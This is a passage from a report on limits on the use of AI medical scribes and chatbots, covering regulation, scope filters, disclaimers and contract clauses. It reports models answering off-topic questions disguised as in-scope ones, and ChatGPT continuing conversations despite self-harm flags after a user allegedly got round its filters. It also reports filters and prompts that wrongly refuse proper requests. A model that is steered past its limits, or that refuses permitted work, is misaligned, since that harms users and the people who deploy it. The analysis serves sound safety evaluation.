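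The finding of eight in 12 is good evidence that a description written at launch can soon be wrong. It is not an estimate for the whole market, because the most widely used scribes may have more features than the rest and may be popular partly for that reason. It also concerns what the products do, not whether they harm patients.

Watching for a change in legal status would miss much of the added risk. Suppose a scribe starts out like the MHRA's Example 2 and gains one feature a year. First it sorts facts from the conversation into a list of current medicines (Example 3). Then it suggests clinical codes for conditions someone mentioned (Example 4). Next it draws on the patient's existing record to draft discharge letters (Example 5). It becomes a medical device only in the fourth year, when it starts to offer "insights" like those in Example 6.

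By then the scribe's hazards have changed three times. A wrong entry in a medicines list may lead to a wrong prescription more directly than the same mistake in the middle of a paragraph. A letter that draws on the old record can pass an error on to a new doctor. A hospital whose safety case covered only the original scribe would have no evidence about either hazard, but neither the hospital nor the supplier would have broken device law.

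Buyers often want products to gain new functions. In their letter, the leaders of NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals to choose scribes that can connect to the electronic patient record, whatever their regulatory status, and predicted that scribes would eventually support ordering medicines and tests. They also asked hospitals to review any change in function that might alter a product's status. Critics of the guidance accept that scribes will gain functions, and the Royal College of Physicians itself wants scribes that help doctors order the right tests. But the critics want a regulator to help hospitals notice when a scribe has changed.

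### Tolerating use that the terms forbid

A company's terms may forbid a use that the company knows is going on. The company then keeps the customers and can invoke the ban against them if something goes wrong.

OpenAI has drawn this criticism for citing its terms in a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, died by suicide, and his family sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025. Carrier Management (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI argued in a court filing that November that Raine had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms and deliberately worked around its safety filters. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of support more than 100 times. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes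 the rule against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family's side also alleges that the company had warning signs. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* states that self-harm flags on Raine's account increased tenfold while ChatGPT continued the conversations. The Center advised the family's legal team, so its account, like OpenAI's, is not neutral.

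OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals suggests that one safeguard worked repeatedly, but also that the system detected the forbidden subject more than 100 times and continued the conversation. That makes it hard to argue that the rule alone prevented such conversations. OpenAI could answer that an automatic response doesn't mean its staff knew, and that cutting off a suicidal teenager might have been worse than continuing to direct him to help. Both are serious points, but they concern how well the safeguards worked, which a ban in the terms doesn't help to settle.

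OpenAI claims that Raine disguised his intentions. If he did, that would strengthen its defence, since no company can respond to a danger that a user successfully hides. The two sides dispute whether he hid it successfully, and their statements in the case so far are arguments rather than a court's findings.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced further, separate suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. If a court agrees, OpenAI will have trouble relying on rules in its terms of use that its public message contradicted. The MHRA applies similar reasoning to the disclaimers in Example 6.

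The same thing can happen with a narrower product than ChatGPT. Suppose the scribe's contract bans its use in consultations with an interpreter, but the supplier's logs show two languages in 8% of recordings. Once somebody at the supplier has seen that figure, the supplier can no longer treat those consultations as outside the system's use in its safety case. It has to test the scribe on them, block its use in them, or admit that they add an unmeasured risk.

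### Why suppliers should state limits anyway

Safety cases still need limits on use, because nobody can validate a product for every use. By the rule of three, a supplier needs about 300 notes without an error to show an error rate below 1% in one setting. Ten settings would take 3,000 notes, which would cost about £15,000 to check at £5 each, the rate Asgari and colleagues' checkers received. But ten settings, ten languages and five medical specialties make 500 combinations. Testing each one separately would take 150,000 notes and cost about £750,000, and the supplier might have to start again with a new model.

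So the defence is sound for rare combinations but much weaker for common ones. A supplier can't reasonably test its scribe on a Welsh speaker with a stammer in a sleep clinic. But if one in 12 consultations at its customers' hospitals involves an interpreter, it can reasonably check the 300 notes.

Clear limits also help buyers. A hospital that reads "we have not tested this with children" can run its own test, choose another product or keep the scribe out of its children's clinic. Treating every stated limit as an evasion gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about gaps in their evidence, or not to look for them.

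A supplier can also fairly argue that it shouldn't be liable for everything customers do against clear instructions. The supplier of a scribe can't see that a clinic is short of staff, and it has no authority over the doctor who files notes unread. If it were liable, it might reasonably refuse to sell to the clinics that most need help. This argument works only when the customer can follow the instructions and knows something the supplier doesn't. It fails for Air Canada, because Moffatt couldn't have known which part of the airline's website was wrong, and the airline could have found out by reading it.

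### Telling an honest limit from an evasive one

A reader usually can't tell why a limit was set. It is easier to compare the limit with the evidence, the advertising and how people use the product.

| Compare the limit with | Signs of an honest limit | Signs of an evasive one |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | It matches a gap or a bad result | It is so broad that it matches nothing in particular |
| The advertising | What remains is still what the maker sells | It excludes the main reason to buy the product |
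| What users know | Users can tell when they have reached it | Users would need the answer they came for |
| Actual use | The supplier counts breaches and responds | The supplier mentions breaches only after someone is hurt |

The limit "Do not use with an interpreter, because we tested no such consultations" does well on the first three comparisons, because a doctor knows whether there is an interpreter in the room and the scribe is still useful for most patients. "Not for clinical decision-making" does badly, because doctors write notes largely so that they and their colleagues can make decisions from them later. No doctor could follow that limit and still make normal use of the notes.

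MyCity's ban on using its answers as professional advice conflicts with its advertising, and it also required business owners to know when an answer about the law was wrong. The disclaimers in Example 6 conflict with the maker's sales material. The dispute between OpenAI and the Raine family is mostly about the last row, and it depends on facts that can only be established from OpenAI's records.

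What a supplier loses by setting a limit is also a clue to whether the limit is genuine. A supplier that keeps its scribe out of consultations with an interpreter loses some sales, or at least produces fewer notes, but it loses nothing by issuing a warning that changes nobody's behaviour. This is only a clue, because a supplier may give up a market that was too small to matter, and a warning can be true even if the supplier loses nothing by issuing it.

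The limit in Example 2, that a scribe only produces summaries for a clinician to review, is the hardest to judge. It matches how the product is advertised, and the clinician knows that review is part of the job. But she can restore a missing symptom only if she remembers it, and she may be reading the summary after seeing 15 other patients that morning. The supplier can honestly rely on this limit only if it has measured how often clinicians notice what is missing.

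## What makes a limit on use hold

A limit set in good faith can still fail on a busy morning. If an AI scribe's contract excludes consultations through an interpreter, something has to prevent the scribe from being used when an interpreter is present. The possible safeguards differ in reliability: the software might block recording, the receptionist might have booked the appointment differently, or the doctor might remember a line in the manual.

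### Design it out, protect, then warn

Safety engineers first try to design a danger out, then add protection against it, and only then warn people about it. For the walk to the swimming pool, a route with no road to cross would remove the main hazard. The traffic lights and the adult in the road protect against it, and telling the 30 nine-year-olds to look both ways warns them about it.

The ranking reflects how many things have to go right for each limit to work. A limit that makes a use impossible works even if nobody is paying attention, but a warning works only if people notice it, understand it, remember it at the right moment and decide to follow it. If each of those four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the warning works 41% of the time.

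The EU AI Act adopts this order for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 9* requires makers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to mitigate the risks they can't eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The MHRA's July 2026 guidance on scribes also ranks warnings last.

A team can use the order to decide where to start looking, but the order doesn't show that a particular filter works. A poor filter can do less good than a clear warning to a careful user.

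### Removing the function

Removing a function is the most reliable limit because someone can check that the function is absent, as with a scribe that has no connection to the prescribing system. Doctronic's hard stops on controlled substances are meant to work the same way.

Software can enforce a limit on use when the limit depends on something the software can check. A hospital can keep a scribe out of the emergency department by not giving that department logins, and out of children's consultations by checking the date of birth in the record. A limit on using the scribe when an interpreter is present is harder to enforce, because the booking system may show a professional interpreter but not a daughter who came along to translate. If the limit is that the scribe must not be used when the clinic is too busy to read the drafts, the software has nothing to check at the time, although a system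 that logs reading times could at least detect the problem afterwards.

Removing a function doesn't restrict what the model writes, so most limits on what it may say need a different safeguard.

### What a scope filter lets through and what it blocks

A scope filter is meant to block requests outside the system's job, but it can miss some of them and can also block proper requests. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 100,000 proper requests a day and 10,000 that it should not answer, such as questions about sleeping pills. The filter stops 95% of the requests it should block and wrongly refuses 2% of the proper ones.

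| | Requests a day | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Proper | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 |

This filter lets through about 500 out-of-scope requests a day, or more than 180,000 a year, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% effective. It also turns away 2,000 customers a day whose requests the assistant is supposed to handle. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 500 requests are about. If most of them are for poems, the filter prevents very little while annoying 2,000 of the bank's customers a day.

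Anyone testing a filter has to report both how often it refuses queries within its domain and how often it accepts queries outside it. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher et al., 2026) combines the two corresponding success rates into a harmonic mean, so a filter scores zero if it refuses everything or accepts everything. This is a sensible way to rank filters, but a safety case needs the separate rates and daily query volumes, because the two mistakes hurt different people.

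### How well models keep to their job

Many products have no separate filter and rely on the model to follow written instructions about its job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 narrow assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and listed what each should answer and refuse. They asked each assistant three kinds of question: ones within its job, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and exam questions that another model had rewritten to look like part of the job. The results below are for English.

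| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Companies have since replaced all six models, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages. Four models did well on both proper and plain off-topic questions, but they refused anywhere from 37% to 99% of disguised off-topic questions. GPT-4o mini turned away more than a third of proper questions, so its apparent strictness is misleading. A supplier that switches to a cheaper model from the same company can't assume that the limit will still hold.

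The test also differs from ordinary use. A bank's assistant does no harm by solving an algebra problem, and few customers disguise one as a question about their account. Dangerous requests usually fall just outside the permitted use, such as a question about chest pain sent to the medical scheduler. Random exam questions rarely resemble those requests, so a good score on this test is weaker evidence than it looks.

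Lei and colleagues tried to strengthen the limit by adding a line after each question that told the model to forget the text above and focus on its standing instructions. GPT-5's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 63% to 73%, and it accepted almost as many proper ones as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate for disguised questions rose far more, from 37% to 94%, but its acceptance rate for proper questions fell from 97% to 57%. At that rate, the model at the imaginary bank would refuse about 43,000 proper requests a day.

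One failure can also lead to others. When Llama 3.3 70B played a human resources assistant, it refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions. After it had answered a single disguised question, it refused only 53% of the plain ones that came next. Mistral's model barely changed on the same measure, though it became much worse at refusing disguised questions. This is a reason to use a separate filter that judges each message without the earlier conversation, but such a filter will miss a forbidden request that the user spreads over several innocent-looking messages.

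### Separate filters and hand-over to a person

Separate filters can also perform poorly. *Fence* (2026) describes a method of training small models as filters, using artificial examples based on a product's real queries. Its off-topic filter was tested on 154 on-topic queries and 46 off-topic ones. The trained filter was right 76% of the time, slightly less than the 77% it would have scored by letting every query through.

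The paper's other score for the trained filter is more favorable. Together, the two scores imply that the filter caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly stopped about 24 of the 154 proper ones. With so few off-topic queries, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, seems to have caught only about two of the 46. When a strong general model does this badly, the written definition of the topic may be partly at fault, because a filter can't enforce a boundary that its owners haven't adequately described.

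A user whose question is blocked still needs another way to get help. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes the assistant that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of biological molecules, runs for scientists submitting their work. A small extra model call classifies each message before the assistant searches its documents, and this filter declines sales pitches, job applications and spam. When a scientist's question is genuine but the documentation doesn't cover it, the assistant can direct them to the support team. This is a good design for a setting where mistakes, such as answering a sales pitch, do little harm.

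Handing blocked requests to staff is expensive at scale. The imaginary bank's filter blocks 11,500 requests a day. If each took three minutes to handle, the bank would need about 72 people on eight-hour days, and around one in six of those requests would have been fine to answer automatically. The bank will be tempted to replace the staff with a fixed message, and then the customer asking about sleeping pills gets a refusal instead of help. A safety case that relies on hand-over should state how many cases it will produce and who will take them at night.

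### Whether people heed a warning

Suppliers rely heavily on disclaimers, but there is little good evidence about their effects. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which 52 people rated short passages about money, health or AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer or one in small text at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and the position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

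In the experiment, participants rated the influence of the bold disclaimer at 3.40 and the banner at 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they also gave a rating of 3.12 in the control condition, which had no disclaimer. An absent disclaimer can't influence anyone, so the ratings mostly measure something other than the disclaimer's influence.

In written comments, some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that it increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. If that reaction is common, a warning could make people rely on a system more. A few comments from a small, highly educated sample can't show how common it is, and Todkar collected opinions rather than observing what people did.

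The study therefore doesn't settle whether disclaimers work. But a supplier that relies on one in its safety case is responsible for showing that it works, and can easily test this by giving the warning to a random half of its users and using the logs to compare how often each half makes out-of-scope requests. Detecting a fall from 8% of conversations to 6% would take about 2,500 conversations in each half, which a popular chatbot could collect in an afternoon.

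### The Airlock workshop

On 5 February 2026 the MHRA brought together companies, clinicians, patient representatives and officials to discuss how to keep language models within their intended purpose. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator works through difficult cases with manufacturers. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views and states that it is not MHRA policy. It is useful as informed opinion, but the delegates ran no experiment.

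The delegates discussed two products. The first, TORTUS, is a scribe that its maker had registered as a Class I medical device. Researchers at the same company carried out Asgari and colleagues' audit. The second was Nu, an AI health coach that the digital healthcare provider Numan marketed as a wellness tool. Numan wanted Nu to explain customers' blood test results, and the delegates felt that using personal medical data this way could turn the coach into a medical device.

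The delegates thought simple disclaimers were not enough, either to decide a product's status or to keep patients safe. They wanted manufacturers to build in technical guardrails, such as restricting answers to predefined uses, disabling diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools, and prompting users to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk. The third is itself a kind of warning, but it appears when it is relevant. The delegates also doubted that members of the public could tell when a product was operating outside its validated purpose, and suggested that clinicians and the health system act as "smoke detectors".

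One of their distinctions seems shaky. They regarded an output such as "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease", because the second leaves the decision to the user. A frightened person could easily act the same way on both. If a regulator adopted this distinction, a supplier could keep its product's answers from counting as medical advice by adding one word to each.

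The delegates also saw that guardrails can backfire. If Nu refuses to explain a blood test, the customer may paste the results into a general chatbot that has no such limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that Nu would give a harmful explanation to 50 of 1,000 customers. If Nu refuses all 1,000, and 700 of them ask a general chatbot that gives a harmful explanation 8% of the time, 56 people receive one. The refusal means that six more people receive a harmful explanation, although none of them get it from Nu. Nobody at the workshop offered real figures, but a supplier could get them by asking a sample of refused users what they did next.

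The delegates said that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice. That would remove the alternative, but neither Numan nor a hospital can bring it about, and it would harm people who have no other source of advice. It would also benefit companies that compete with general chatbots. A more practical answer is to offer customers something better than a refusal, such as a call with a nurse.

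Finally, the delegates proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which a manufacturer would publish its reasons for thinking a product is not a medical device and explain how it stops the product from gaining medical functions. The MHRA could not enforce the statement, because the product would by definition be outside device law. A hospital can make the statement stronger by copying it into the contract, so that the manufacturer breaches the contract if its scribe starts suggesting diagnoses.

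### What European law requires, and when

The EU AI Act has detailed rules about limits on use, but most of them don't apply yet. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives medical devices as an example of such products. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management.

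Once the duties start, they will cover much of what a good non-use boundary needs. Makers will have to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test against thresholds they set beforehand. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger people. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow those instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

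A deployer that changes the purpose can take on the maker's duties. Suppose a hospital buys a general assistant for drafting emails and uses it to triage emergency patients, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes the hospital the "provider", the Act's term for the organisation responsible for the system's safety. The hospital would then need its own risk management, testing and documentation. This deters a hospital with a legal department, but a doctor who starts pasting symptoms into the assistant probably doesn't know the rule.

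The original supplier normally has to help the new provider by sharing technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It seems fair not to make a company support a use that it forbade. But the exception also gives every supplier a reason to write the ban, even if the supplier does nothing to enforce it, and a hospital that ignores the ban has the greatest need to know how the system fails.

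According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. Of the duties that apply now, this is the most relevant to a chatbot, but it is modest because it doesn't cover informing customers which questions they shouldn't ask.

The Act takes a much firmer approach in one area. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned certain systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems intended to generate such images. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate them, if the provider lacks adequate technical safeguards. Stating a different purpose doesn't exempt the provider, and its safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their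 likelihood. The rule covers only an extreme harm, but it shows that a law can depend on whether a limit works, not just on the system's stated purpose.

### Intended use in the United States

American device law also begins with what the maker intends, but it allows more kinds of evidence. Under section 801.4 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA can infer a device's intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A company would therefore struggle to claim that a scribe with a button marked "suggest diagnosis" is only a typing aid. But under the same section, if the FDA has authorised a device for one use, the company's knowledge that doctors also use it for another is not enough by itself to show that the company intends the second use.

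In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide on care. This software is exempt from device regulation if it meets certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. The revised guidance is more lenient than the previous version toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

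The condition about independent review is better than a disclaimer because it affects the design, since the software has to show its reasons. But it requires only that doctors be able to check those reasons, and automation bias makes it risky to assume that they do.

### Who would notice a breach

A limit on use may fail for years if nobody monitors it. In England, monitoring falls largely to the deployer. In their July 2026 letter, NHS England and the MHRA asked hospital boards to confirm that their scribe contracts give them rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes in function, including when the supplier updates the AI model. They also asked boards to have clear arrangements for reporting incidents and to investigate a product's limitations before buying it.

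These are the right things to ask for, because a hospital can't check a limit if the supplier holds the logs. But the letter sets no thresholds and includes no guidance on what a board should do when the monitoring finds a problem. A single hospital may also struggle to get these terms from a large supplier. NHS England has promised commercial guidance as part of its national support, and a standard clause in that guidance would help small buyers most.

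National reporting has so far picked up very few problems with scribes. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme lets professionals and the public report problems with medical products. Data shared with the trade journal HSJ showed five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026, concerning incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts told the journal that many providers don't know about the scheme or are too busy to use it. The imaginary practice, with its fairly good scribe, would alone add about 200 major inventions to its records each year, so five reports from a whole country are strong evidence of under-reporting and almost no evidence about safety.

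The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has reached a similar view. Its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that hospitals are adopting scribes faster than anyone has understood the safety implications, and that the routes for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks. HSSIB announced an investigation on 6 August 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), eight days after the letter to boards. It will examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, what the risks are, and who considers themselves accountable, locally and nationally. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so family practices will have to judge how much of it applies to them.

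Outsiders may have little power to stop a product that goes wrong. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and powers to halt deployment among the things missing from British AI law. The committee was writing about the most advanced general models, and the MHRA has powers over medical devices. But those powers don't cover a scribe that is not a medical device, so the contract is the buyer's main way to enforce a limit on its use.

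### A model boundary clause

The clause below is for the imaginary practice. It covers one limit, and the practice would need a similar clause for each of its other limits.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Limit | The scribe must not draft notes of consultations that involve an interpreter, whether a professional or a relative. |
| Reason | Nobody has tested the scribe on such consultations. The practice will reconsider after clinicians have checked 313 test drafts and found no more than two major inventions. |
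| Enforcement | The scribe stays off during any appointment with a booked interpreter. If it detects a second language, it discards the draft and tells the doctor to write the note. |
| Monitoring signal | Each month, the practice manager compares the interpreting agency's invoices with the list of drafted notes. A clinician also listens to 100 recordings of patients whose main language is not English. |
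| Trigger for withdrawal | The senior partner switches the scribe off for all patients if two invoices match drafted notes in one month, or if four of the 100 recordings include an interpreter. It stays off until the supplier has found and fixed the cause. |

The invoices are a good signal because they don't depend on the software that enforces the limit. An interpreter who turned up has reason to send an invoice even if the booking system lost the appointment and the language detector missed the conversation. Relatives who interpret don't send invoices, so somebody also has to listen to recordings. The 100 recordings are far more informative if they come from patients whose main language is not English than if they are chosen at random.

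The practice can also check that the trigger is set sensibly. If interpreters appear in 1% of the recordings it samples from, the sample will reach the trigger of four by chance in about 2% of months. If they appear in 8%, it will do so in about 96% of months. The contract should let the practice stop paying while the scribe is off, which gives the supplier a reason to fix the problem quickly and removes one reason for the senior partner to hesitate over switching it off.
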